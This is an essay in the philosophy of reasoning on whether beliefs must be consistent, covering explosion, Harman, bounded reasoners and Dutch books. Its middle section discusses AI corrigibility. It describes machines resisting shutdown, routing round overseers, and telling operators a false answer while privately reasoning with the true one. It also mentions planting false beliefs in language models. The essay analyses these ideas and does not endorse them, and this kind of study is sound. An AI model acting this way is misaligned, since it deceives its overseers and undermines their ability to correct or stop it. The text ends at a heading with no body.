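# Whether an ideal reasoner must keep its beliefs consistent, and what a detected contradiction should do

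## What it means for a reasoner's beliefs to be consistent

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. Philosophers have long treated consistency as a minimum condition of rational thought. Kant described the principles of logic as rules without which nobody can use the understanding at all, and Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, held that the laws of logic prescribe how anyone who thinks at all ought to think. *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability* (2002) uses "the conservative position" for the traditional view that inconsistent beliefs are always unreasonable. Philosophers have argued over that view since the 1960s. They disagree about whether even an ideal reasoner must have wholly consistent beliefs, and about what any reasoner should do on finding a contradiction.

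A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three cannot, so a reasoner who only compared her beliefs two at a time would miss the inconsistency.

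Formal epistemology, which builds mathematical models of belief, defines consistency using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines a set of propositions as consistent if and only if at least one world belongs to all of them. If A, B and C are the cook's three beliefs, then A∩B, A∩C and B∩C each contain some worlds, but A∩B∩C is empty.

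Strictly, a contradiction is a pair of the form P and not-P, and none of the cook's beliefs directly denies another. But one step of inference produces such a pair. If she is a great cook and great cooks never overcook eggs, then she has not overcooked these eggs, yet she believes that she has. So people often say they have found a contradiction in their beliefs when they have found an inconsistent set, and this looser usage does little harm.

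Consistency is a weaker requirement than truth, because a set of beliefs can be consistent even if all of them are false. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he also believes that he can fly, his beliefs are consistent but absurd. If he instead believes that he cannot fly, his beliefs are inconsistent, even though this last one is true. An inconsistent set must contain at least one false belief.

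An inconsistency also doesn't show which belief is false, so someone can be certain that their beliefs clash and have no idea which one to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which of these beliefs is wrong, but they can still agree that Ravi should not hold both. Philosophers call this kind of fault structural irrationality, to distinguish it from a failure to respond to one's evidence.

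### Closure, full belief and credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* distinguishes consistency from closure, the requirement to believe whatever one's beliefs jointly imply. A person can have consistent beliefs but fail to draw their consequences, which violates closure. Closure also does not prohibit inconsistent beliefs, since it only requires a person to keep drawing conclusions from them.

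Closure nevertheless implies consistency, given two assumptions about disbelief. Suppose a reasoner has n beliefs that cannot all be true. Any n−1 of them imply that the remaining one is false, so closure requires her to believe both that claim and its negation. The first assumption is that believing the negation of a claim is the same as disbelieving the claim, and the second is that nobody can believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. If both hold, nobody with inconsistent beliefs can satisfy closure. Someone who wants to permit inconsistent beliefs must therefore give up closure or reject one of the assumptions.

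The discussion so far has treated belief as all-or-nothing, which philosophers call full belief. On this view, a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement. But people are surer of some beliefs than others. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but with a confidence of about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Such a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, is called a credence.

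Credences, or degrees of confidence, are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require that logical truths get 1 and that the credence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, uses "probabilism" for the view that a person's credences should be coherent in this sense. Incoherence, like inconsistency, lies in how the attitudes combine. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in p, and so of either 0.40 or 0.39 in not-p. Credences of 0.61 in p and 0.40 in not-p are then each acceptable, but together they add up to 1.01 rather than 1.

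Coherent credences do not guarantee consistent full beliefs. Suppose the cook comes to think that exactly one of her three beliefs is false but has no idea which. She can then coherently have a credence of two-thirds in each. If two-thirds were enough for full belief, she would fully believe all three claims, which cannot all be true. Many philosophers do tie full belief to a credence threshold, though usually a higher one. The Lockean thesis, in the form Jackson calls traditional, is that one ought to believe a claim if and only if one has a rational high credence in it. Other philosophers take full belief as basic and explain credence in terms of it, and still others treat the two as independent. Until this disagreement is settled, showing that credences must be coherent does not establish that full beliefs must be consistent.

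### How one contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a single contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this explosion. The proof takes four lines. Let P be "the milk is in the fridge" and Q be "the neighbour owns a racehorse", and suppose someone accepts both P and not-P.

1. The milk is in the fridge. (This is P.)
2. The milk is in the fridge or the neighbour owns a racehorse. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.)
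3. The milk is not in the fridge. (This is not-P.)
4. The neighbour owns a racehorse. (At least one part of line 2 must hold, and line 3 rules out the milk.)

People make each of these moves every day. The trouble comes from combining them. Line 2 holds only because P is true, but line 4 then rules out P because it is false. The same steps would prove any other claim, including that the neighbour does not own a racehorse.

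Defining implication by possible worlds gives the same result more abstractly. A set of propositions implies Q if Q is true in every possible world where all of them are true. Inconsistent propositions are never all true in the same world, so there can be no counterexample, and they imply everything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised April 2026) credits the four-line argument that a contradiction implies every statement to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, though it is now usually named after the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Apparently nobody in antiquity accepted this principle, and it became standard only when logic took mathematical form towards the end of the nineteenth century. Some logicians still reject it and work with paraconsistent logics, in which it does not hold.

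Together, explosion and closure imply that a reasoner with inconsistent beliefs would have to believe everything. The cook, whose beliefs about the eggs are inconsistent, would have to believe both that her neighbour owns a racehorse and that he does not. No actual person with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. One explanation is that classical logic is wrong about what contradictions imply. Another, which keeps classical logic, is that people need not believe everything their beliefs imply.

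### Implication and inference

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the best-known defence of that denial. In *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), he treats reasoning as a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can remove beliefs as well as add them. Logic is about which statements follow from which. Textbooks blur the difference when they call a pattern such as modus ponens (from P and "if P then Q", infer Q) a rule of inference. Modus ponens always holds as a fact about implication, but it often fails as advice about belief. If Q is absurd or conflicts with good evidence, it is sensible to stop believing either P or "if P then Q".

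The same holds for any pattern of implication. *Inference vs. Implication* (Zach, 2005) reproduces a passage in which Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni apply the point to "all F are G" and "a is F". These premises imply that a is G, but it does not follow that someone who believes them may infer this, let alone that she must. The cook's opinions of herself and of great cooks imply that her eggs are fine, but if she can see that they are rubbery, she would be foolish to conclude that they are fine. She would do better to think a little less of her cooking, or of great cooks. Explosion is much less worrying on this account. Someone who sees that her contradictory beliefs about milk imply that the neighbour owns a racehorse has learned only about her beliefs.

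Harman also resisted closure because any belief implies endlessly many trivialities, and a finite mind that stored them all would have no room for anything else. This reason applies even when the conclusions are true and harmless. He therefore distinguishes explicit beliefs from implicit ones. Nearly everyone believes implicitly that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, because it follows so obviously from what they believe explicitly, and such beliefs take up no space. He assumes that the rules of reasoning govern explicit beliefs. John Broome objects to closure on the grounds, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that every statement implies itself, so closure would require people to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they came to believe it.

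Logic still has some bearing on reasoning. In *Change in View* (reprinted online in 2012), Harman allows that if one's beliefs immediately imply a claim, that can be a reason to believe it. Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic, proposes a stronger link, that a person who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises while failing to believe its conclusion. The cook can comply with this norm by dropping a premise, so the norm avoids Harman's first complaint. It does less to prevent clutter, since anyone who keeps her premises ought still to believe every trivial conclusion she recognises as following from them.

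The logician Koji Tanaka opposes Harman's separation of logic from reasoning, which he says has become close to an orthodoxy. He argues that anyone who rejects explosion should also reject Harman's position, and he builds a general case against it from an analysis of paraconsistent logic. Even so, it is hard to dispute the modest point about the eggs, that someone who finds that their beliefs imply Q may drop a belief instead of adding Q.

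### Ideal and bounded reasoners

Harman's worry about clutter concerns finite minds. An ideal reasoner has no limits of memory, time or logical skill, but it can be mistaken about the world because its evidence may be incomplete or misleading. Most of the models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on formal representations assume such a reasoner. They treat it as logically omniscient, meaning it sees every implication of its beliefs at once. The models of full belief also require its beliefs to be closed and free of contradiction. Ian Hacking, Daniel Garber and Richard Pettigrew have each suggested ways to relax the assumption of omniscience.

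A bounded reasoner has finite memory and computing time, so it can fall far short of an ideal reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic's normative status describes someone who believes the standard axioms of arithmetic, which imply a surprising claim whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. It would be odd to blame her for not believing that claim, and just as odd to blame her for an inconsistency that would take an equally long proof to reveal.

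Even a very fast reasoner cannot always determine whether its beliefs are consistent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paraconsistent logic notes, no general algorithm exists for logical falsehood. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find any contradiction that exists. But if the search has found nothing so far, there may be no contradiction, or the search may not have run long enough, and no general method can determine which. Every computer program is therefore a bounded reasoner, however much faster than a human it is. Symons, in *Explaining the Virtue of Consistency*, concludes that finite agents with many beliefs will generally be unable to know that they have achieved consistency, even setting aside the effort of checking.

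For bounded reasoners, then, it matters a great deal whether they have noticed an inconsistency. The cook may have formed her opinion of great cooks years ago and never considered it alongside her beliefs about this morning's eggs. Her inconsistency is then unnoticed. It is also local, because it involves only three beliefs and the rest are in order. Once she considers the three together, she has a detected contradiction and must decide what to do about it. An ideal reasoner sees everything its beliefs imply, so it notices any inconsistency among them.

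### What the disagreement is about

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions. The normative question is whether a reasoner's beliefs ought to be consistent. The predictive question is whether the beliefs of a sufficiently capable mind will in fact become consistent. The practical question is what a reasoner should do when it finds that its beliefs are inconsistent.

Whether beliefs ought to be consistent, whether a capable mind's beliefs tend to become consistent, and what to do about a contradiction are separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others. Consistency might be required even if no finite mind ever achieves it. A capable mind might drift towards consistency because inconsistencies cause it trouble, even if having some were not irrational. A person who is sure that her beliefs ought to be consistent, and discovers that they are not, still does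 not know which of them to change, or whether to change any of them today. The first question also has different answers for different reasoners, since a standard that suits an ideal reasoner may be unreasonable for a bounded one.

The conservative position is that beliefs ought always to be consistent. Probabilists apply the corresponding standard, coherence, to credences. Some philosophers disagree with the conservatives and hold that a rational person may have beliefs they know to be inconsistent.

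The strongest prediction is that a highly capable mind cannot keep even a local inconsistency. A rival view is that minds hold their beliefs in fragments, each internally consistent and guiding only some of their thought and action.

Answers vary most on the practical question of what a reasoner should do when it finds a contradiction. Harman thinks people who see no easy way to resolve one should sometimes tolerate it and try to keep it isolated. Many paraconsistent logicians would let a reasoner keep drawing conclusions from inconsistent information, using a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every claim. Theorists of belief revision study how to add and remove beliefs while keeping the full set consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* identifies the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, as the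 dominant theory. Researchers on logical uncertainty think a bounded reasoner should expect to find contradictions and should assign credences to claims about what its own beliefs imply.

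## The claim that a highly capable mind cannot keep a local inconsistency

The prediction that a capable mind will lose even its local inconsistencies comes mainly from writers on artificial intelligence, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that facts are evidence about other facts, and that a more capable mind can infer more from this evidence. As a mind becomes more capable, a false belief planted in it will therefore conflict with more of what it knows. This argument doesn't depend on explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement. Someone can have contradictory beliefs about milk and no opinion about racehorses, and presumably a machine could too.

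### Why a false belief is hard to isolate

Yudkowsky described these traces in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), an essay about lying. In one example, someone hands a geologist a pebble and claims that it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. She may see at once that this is false, because the pebble is the wrong kind of rock or isn't worn enough. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know what would give the lie away, and he thinks liars often can't cover up the evidence against them because they don't know it exists. One lie also tends to require others. In another example, a man invents a business trip and says that the negotiations were secret. His friend is impressed and wants to ring his boss, so he has to claim that the boss is out of the office.

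In a sequel, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky discusses people who deceive themselves. In one example, a man believes there is a dragon in his garage. When someone asks for his evidence, he replies that beliefs about dragons don't need any. When she explains why beliefs in general need evidence, he falls back on the thought that he could still be right. To protect one belief about his garage, he has rejected a rule he needs for everything else. Yudkowsky thinks creationists' errors spread in the same way, from particular facts about living things to the theory of evolution, and then to what scientists mean by the word "theory".

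The man with the dragon may well have consistent beliefs by the end, but he got them by becoming worse at reasoning. A mind can protect a falsehood by damaging whatever would expose it, but this makes the mind less capable, which is why the prediction is only about capable minds.

Yudkowsky acknowledges, though, that some falsehoods are safe from detection. A penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but nobody could tell from studying the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails, because random noise is far larger than the effect. A geologist among his readers told him that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so one of his own examples of a detectable lie would have gone undetected. A very capable mind might be wrong for ever about how a particular penny landed. The argument works best for beliefs that a great deal else depends on, and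 Yudkowsky's later examples, arithmetic and the shape of the Earth, are among the most connected beliefs.

### A machine that says 222 + 222 = 555

The arithmetical example comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He uses it to explain why he thinks it is hard to build a corrigible machine, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine with almost any goal will achieve less of it if switched off, so he expects a capable machine to resist. He compares training it to be corrigible anyway to taking a system that has learned the common core of arithmetic from working through problems and training it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Developers might manage this for problems like those used in training, but he thinks the exception would very probably break on new problems far from them.

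Suppose the machine accepts the false sum but keeps the rest of its arithmetic, including the fact that 222 + 222 = 444. It can then derive the following by ordinary rules.

1. 444 = 555. (Both equal 222 + 222.)
2. 0 = 111. (Subtract 444 from each side.)
3. 0 = 1. (Divide each side by 111.)
4. 0 = n, for any number n. (Multiply each side by n.)

If 222 + 222 = 555, then every number equals zero, so all numbers are equal. This proof is more troubling than the one about the milk and the racehorse, because that one depends on an "or" statement that nobody would have any reason to form, while this one uses steps that a machine takes whenever it calculates. The machine can produce conflicting answers before it reaches line 4. Asked for 223 + 223, it can add the columns and get 446, or it can notice that each number is one more than 222, add 2 to 555, and get 557.

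However, the derivation does not prove that a machine must give up the false sum. In arithmetic modulo 111, counting returns to 0 at 111, much as the hours start again on a clock. Since 222 is 2 × 111 and 555 is 5 × 111, both count as 0, so 222 + 222 = 555 amounts to 0 + 0 = 0, which is true. Lines 1 and 2 are also true, but line 3 doesn't follow, because dividing by 111 would be dividing by zero. This kind of arithmetic is consistent, and mathematicians use it routinely. So a machine could consistently believe the sum if it gave up the belief that 111 differs from 0 and the rule that lets it divide by 111. It would be wrong about apples, since 111 apples are not the same as no apples, but it would have to count apples to find this out. Consistency alone gives it no reason to drop the sum rather than the rule.

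A designer could also redefine the plus sign to mean ordinary addition except for 222 and 222. If done carefully, this produces no contradiction. Readers discussing the essay online pointed out that the machine would then have little use for the plus sign. If Alice and Bob have 222 apples each, the machine still needs an operation that gives their total, and it can easily construct one. For example, it could multiply each number by four, add the results and divide by four. For 222 and 222 this gives 888 + 888 = 1,776, a quarter of which is 444, so the machine gets the ordinary total without using the exception, which is still in place.

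One of these readers also wrote the fullest defence of Yudkowsky's comparison, arguing that a machine needs some process to detect surprises, trace them to the beliefs responsible and change those beliefs if it is not to stay wrong for long. Sooner or later the machine will see the result of putting 222 things together with 222 others. To preserve the false belief about the sum, its designers would have to protect that belief from the process of correction. They would also have to protect the safeguard itself, or the same process would remove it.

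The next argument in the claim's defence is that a capable machine looks for general principles and builds a picture of the world that runs from particular cases up to laws, so it needs to check that the levels agree. It will compare the false sum with 2 + 2 = 4, or with the facts that two 111s make 222 and four make 444. If it finds a mismatch, it can rethink the sum or make new observations, and either is likely to expose the exception.

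The last step of the defence is that even if the designers somehow block all of this, they may still not get what they wanted. The machine might decide that people treat this one question as a memory game with a fixed answer. It would then tell its operators 555 while privately calculating the correct answer, 444, and using it to make plans.

This last possibility changes what the argument predicts, because a machine with a private translation has no inconsistent beliefs about the sum, only a habit of giving a false answer. Asking for the sum wouldn't distinguish it from a machine with the false belief, since both would answer 555. A test would need a task that depends on the sum without mentioning it, such as ordering meals for two camps of 222 people. Researchers have since planted false beliefs in language models and looked for differences of roughly this kind.

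One participant in the discussion, who had written a paper on the question, did not accept the comparison. This participant thought that anyone able to build a general artificial intelligence could easily build one that believed 222 + 222 = 555, and that the ability would be useful for safety. Yudkowsky's claim is about what developers can do with present methods, at the first attempt that matters. In MIRI's version of the list, he says that he is not claiming anything is impossible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

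### The flat Earth

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave a longer version of the argument in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine developers who try to make an AI believe that the Earth is flat by training it on texts in which only flat-earthers discuss the planet's shape. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might give something like ChatGPT a genuine belief that the Earth is flat, but they don't expect the belief to survive as the AI gets better at thinking.

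Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could infer the Earth's shape from many other facts. Ships look different as they cross the horizon, and Eratosthenes worked out the planet's circumference more than two thousand years ago from shadows and trigonometry. Even if the developers kept every satellite photograph from the AI, it could still reason from tides, hurricanes and the orbits of the planets. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention someone who notices that the distances between three cities don't behave as they would in a triangle. Strictly, any three distances on a globe also fit some flat triangle, so it takes angles or a fourth city to reveal the problem. For example, the North Pole and two points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other are all about 10,000 kilometres apart. A flat triangle with equal sides has angles of 60 degrees, but a traveller who measured the corners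 of this one would find three right angles.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the world is much too complicated for a capable AI to store its beliefs in a long table of facts, where developers could change the entry for the Earth's shape and leave everything else alone. Even the chess computer Deep Blue could not work by looking up positions, apart from its book of openings. They conclude that a capable AI must have general mechanisms that build a unified picture of the world, and that these mechanisms will keep producing the belief that the Earth is round. A scientist who forgot this fact would rediscover it. If surgeons could alter the neurons that represent the conclusion, a clever patient might still notice that something was inconsistent, and that something was stopping her from seeing what it was. If she could also build new minds, she might build one without the blockage.

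Yudkowsky and Soares make a concession, as the 2022 list does. They assume that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build one that predicts the world superbly and also thinks it is flat. But they call the error fragile, and expect the AI's ordinary correction of mistakes to remove it, much as a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein to see that Newton's theory was wrong.

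TsviBT makes a still more general claim in a forum post, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*. TsviBT argues that a highly capable mind must have a source of knowledge, and that this source involves deep changes to the mind. So much change implies that the pursuit of goals is acting strongly on everything in the mind, including its concepts and how it stores information, so nothing will last unless it has to. On this view, a planted falsehood would be at risk even if no evidence ever contradicted it, because the mind might rebuild the part containing it for an unrelated reason.

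None of these arguments shows how quickly a capable mind would remove an inconsistency. A mind has to notice a conflict before it can remove it, and no general method can tell in every case whether a set of beliefs is free of conflicts. The belief that the Earth is flat is easy to correct, since evidence against it turns up daily and the inference is short. A mind might take centuries to find a conflict between two remote theorems, or never find it. The examples support the prediction for beliefs that the mind uses often and can check easily, but they give much less support to the claim that a capable mind cannot keep any local inconsistency.

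### Loosemore's argument that contradictions make machines safe

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher then at Wells College, started from a similar premise and concluded that the machines Yudkowsky fears would correct themselves. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks stories in which an AI does what its designers wrote rather than what they wanted. In the title example, which comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, designers program a computer to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The designers protest that this is a mistake, but the machine carries on.

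Loosemore thinks that such stories rest on an assumption he calls the doctrine of logical infallibility. Under this doctrine, the machine can attach probabilities to its conclusions, but once it has reached one, it will not consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever the evidence. Loosemore points out that an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning goes wrong. It would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of resources, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. He finds it incredible that an intelligent system could tolerate being certain that it was fallible while having to act as if it were not.

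In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds two reasons why the machine could not tolerate the conflict. The first is that a contradiction at the core of a logical system spreads through its knowledge and eventually makes the system fail, which he says beginners in AI routinely learn. This is the idea behind the principle of explosion, and it applies only to a machine that keeps drawing conclusions from a contradiction it has found. His second reason is better. A machine that dismisses overwhelming evidence about the dopamine plan has probably dismissed evidence throughout its development, which makes it hard to see how it became superintelligent.

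Loosemore expects the machine to ask for a new design, or to give itself one. He favours what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and no single statement of a goal decides everything. He also expects checking code to make the final decisions in the new design, by comparing the machine's plans with what its designers say they intended. Yudkowsky had earlier praised checking code but worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine didn't check with them first. In his view, Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency takes priority over every other instruction.

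Yudkowsky and Loosemore both think that a capable machine will find a conflict in its own design and remove it, but they disagree about which part it will remove. Yudkowsky thinks the machine's deference to people is the exception, and that general reasoning will gradually remove it. Loosemore thinks the machine will instead give up its rigid adherence to a literal reading of its instructions, so deference will survive. Their shared premise can't settle this disagreement, for the same reason that consistency couldn't determine whether to reject the false sum or the rule of division.

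Loosemore also probably hasn't found a contradiction. "I am fallible" conflicts with "I am infallible", but the machine in the story can act on its conclusions without believing that it is infallible. A surgeon who knows that surgeons make mistakes can still operate without holding inconsistent beliefs. But she would be wrong to ignore a nurse who says that this is the wrong patient. Whether the machine is doing anything like that depends on its goal.

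### Whether a goal can contradict a belief

One of the first replies to the longer essay made the point with a formula called B001, which the designers write as their definition of benevolence and program the machine to maximise. The formula doesn't capture what they meant, which was B002. A superintelligent machine may come to believe both that its makers wanted B002 and that it is maximising B001. Since both beliefs are true, they cannot be inconsistent. The machine also has no motive to switch to B002, because that would produce less B001. It can listen to every protest, update its beliefs about what humans want, and still fit the drips.

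Loosemore replied that this only repeated the story his essay had rebutted. He said he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary human sense, and that the essay was entirely about the gap between that sense and the machine's definition. When another reader accused him of switching between the two senses, he declined to pursue the point. He later described the machine he had in mind as one that realises its plan is a mistake but has to carry it out anyway. He agreed that certain planning mechanisms would produce such behaviour, but they didn't worry him because he thought they would make a machine too erratic to learn enough to outwit humanity.

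This answer no longer relies on a contradiction and is now a questionable prediction about how machines develop. A machine devoted to B001 has every reason to get its chemistry and engineering right, since errors there would leave it with less B001. The dopamine plan is an error only by the standards of the machine's makers, so it is no reason to think the machine ignores evidence in general.

Loosemore would be right about a machine whose goal was to do whatever its makers meant by happiness. Their protests would be evidence about that goal, and a machine that ignored them would be failing by its own standards. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a similar design, in which an AI infers a person's goals from her actions and tries to serve them. In its example, a robot babysitter has instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays,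 but one Saturday the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. A robot built to serve her goals would treat the barricade as information about what to do. Yudkowsky objects that once such a robot has learned everything it can about her goals, further protests give it no new information, so it has no reason to defer to her even if its conclusions are slightly wrong.

The difference between goals and beliefs also causes difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from false beliefs to unwanted restraints. They treat the two as parallel because a tendency to believe falsehoods makes an AI worse at predicting, and a failure to protect its goals makes it worse at achieving them. An AI that learns to save merchants money by cutting a middleman out of a delivery network has learned to spot obstacles and go round them, and sometimes its human overseers will be the obstacle. Developers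 can train it to dislike doing anything the overseers would disapprove of, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to training it to dislike questions about the shape of the Earth. Going round the overseers often does work, and a capable AI will notice that.

A mind can notice this without acting on it. A bookkeeper may know exactly how to embezzle enough money to buy a house. Her honesty isn't a false belief about banking, so learning more about banking won't correct it. Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in the MIRI list. When a belief is wrong, "reality hits back" at the predictions it leads to, and training can fix the fault. Nothing comparable corrects a choice of goals, and a mind could settle on any of a great many goals and keep it.

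But if nothing corrects goals, and developers could give a machine the goal of deferring to people, then nothing would correct that goal either. The comparison with 222 + 222 = 555 therefore also has to assume that deference will be a restriction on how the machine pursues its goals, rather than one of them. Complying would then set back the machine's goals, so it would always have a motive to evade the restriction. Yudkowsky has some grounds for this assumption. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. This is evidence that deference is hard to specify as a goal, but it falls well short of showing that a deferential machine would have inconsistent beliefs.

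### Whether the argument needs a particular kind of machine

Loosemore accuses his opponents of considering only one kind of mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as statements with a clear meaning, derives new statements by rules that preserve truth, and picks the action that scores highest on a measure of how good the results would be. He says no existing example can function in the world at a human level, but he counts about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences because he thinks human minds work that way.

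Loosemore's own argument, however, seems to need the logical kind of machine. A contradiction can spread through a machine that derives statements from other statements. In a swarm relaxation system the constraints are weak, so the system can settle with some of them unsatisfied. It would reach a compromise between two conflicting constraints. If Loosemore is right about which design is better, the better machine is also the one that could most easily tolerate a local inconsistency.

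Participants in the online discussion raised the same difficulty more generally. Loosemore seemed to them to assume a homogeneous machine, in which any belief can interact with any other, and then to wonder what could keep two contradictory beliefs apart. A machine with separate parts needs no special mechanism to do this. How easily it can check itself for contradictions, if it can at all, depends on its design.

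Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker assumption. They say that nobody knows what mechanisms a smart AI will use to form its beliefs, and they argue only that a table of facts could not cope with the world. That seems right, but a mind can be more than a table of facts without having a single unified picture. It might have several general mechanisms, each good at its own work, and seldom compare their results. Human minds are at least partly like this. People keep beliefs in compartments, and some have done excellent science while holding religious or political beliefs that clash with it.

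The prediction holds only if a mind's error correction reaches all of its beliefs and correcting a given error is worth the effort. Trained neural networks, the basis of today's language models, contain no table of facts or list of axioms that an engineer could read. Their developers don't choose how closely one belief is tied to another; that depends on training, and may be different for arithmetic than for a minor fact that appeared in a handful of documents.

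## The case for coherence from betting losses and accuracy

Even if a mind can keep an inconsistency, doing so may be a mistake. The best-known arguments for this aim to show that a rational person's credences must be coherent, that is, obey the laws of probability. One appeals to bets that are certain to lose money, and a later one appeals to accuracy.

### Bets that are certain to lose

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked that if someone's credences broke the laws of probability, a bookmaker could sell them a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened. Such a set is now called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to prove by it.

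Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.6 that her train will be late and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. The argument assumes that a credence of 0.6 makes 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. So she is willing to buy a ticket on each claim, paying £1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20p whatever the train does. If her credences were too low instead, say 0.2 and 0.2, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 40p in total. She would then have to pay out £1, losing 60p.

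Each ticket looks fair by her own credences. She gives the first a 0.6 probability of gaining her 40p and a 0.4 probability of losing her 60p, which averages out at zero. The same is true of the second, so her certain loss comes only from holding both.

A bookmaker can make a similar book against someone who breaks the other laws of probability. Suppose a racegoer has a credence of 0.3 that Bay will win, 0.3 that Grey will win, and only 0.5, instead of 0.6, that one of the two will. The bookmaker sells him a £1 ticket on each horse for 30p, and buys from him, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if either wins. The racegoer is now 10p down, and he stays 10p down whatever the result, because if Bay or Grey wins he collects £1 and pays it to the bookmaker, and if neither wins no ticket pays.

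The Dutch book theorem generalises these examples to any set of betting prices that breaks the laws. In 1955 R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse, that prices which obey the laws never allow such a book with finitely many bets. The argument needs this converse because avoiding incoherence would have little point if coherent people could lose money in the same way.

The argument is still weak as a warning about money. No bookmaker knows the commuter's credences, and she could decline to bet with one who did. She might even profit from being incoherent. If someone let her sell both tickets at 60p each, she would take £1.20 and pay out £1, a certain gain of 20p. Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book, and its possibility seems to count in favour of incoherence if the possibility of a certain loss counts against it. He answers by assuming that people accept bets they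 consider better than fair, as well as bets they consider exactly fair. A coherent commuter with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then make the same 20p, because she values each ticket at 50p and would also sell both at 60p. Only the incoherent commuter would also buy both at that price, and so be certain to lose 20p.

### What the losses are a symptom of

Defenders of the argument reply that the loss matters only as a symptom. On one version of this view, which goes back to Ramsey and was developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, incoherent people value the same thing differently under different descriptions. The commuter's two tickets are together worth exactly £1, since one of them must pay. Yet she would pay £1.20 for the tickets and only £1 for a pound coin.

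Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees that the loss is only a symptom, but he thinks Ramsey and Skyrms misidentify the underlying fault. He imagines beings who have beliefs but no preferences. Suppose one of them is more confident that it is raining than that it is raining or snowing. Something is clearly wrong with this being's beliefs, and it seems strained to say that the problem lies in the bets it would misprice if it acquired preferences.

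Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti could answer that credences are betting preferences, because they defined them that way. Christensen finds this definition hard to combine with the view that the laws of probability are a standard people can fail to meet. Anyone who holds that view must allow that a person can hold a strong belief without the other beliefs that ought to accompany it. Christensen sees no reason to allow this but deny that a person can hold a strong belief without the usual betting preferences.

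In Christensen's own version, a credence gives a person some reason to regard certain odds as fair, whether or not she would bet at them. Someone with a credence of two-thirds may refuse a bet at 2 to 1 because she hates risk, but her credence still supports calling it fair. If a person who knows nothing about trains can work out from the odds alone how to take the commuter's money, the odds are faulty, and so are any credences that support them. Christensen thinks this shows that the laws of probability fit well with what people already find plausible about fair bets, though he does not present it as a conclusive proof.

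A critic can still object to how the argument combines the bets. The commuter's credences support paying 60p for each ticket, but concluding that they support paying £1.20 for both requires a further assumption. That assumption is natural when the sums are small, but it resembles one that people who tolerate inconsistent beliefs reject, which is that good grounds for believing each of several claims are good grounds for believing that all of them are true.

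### Accuracy and the Brier score

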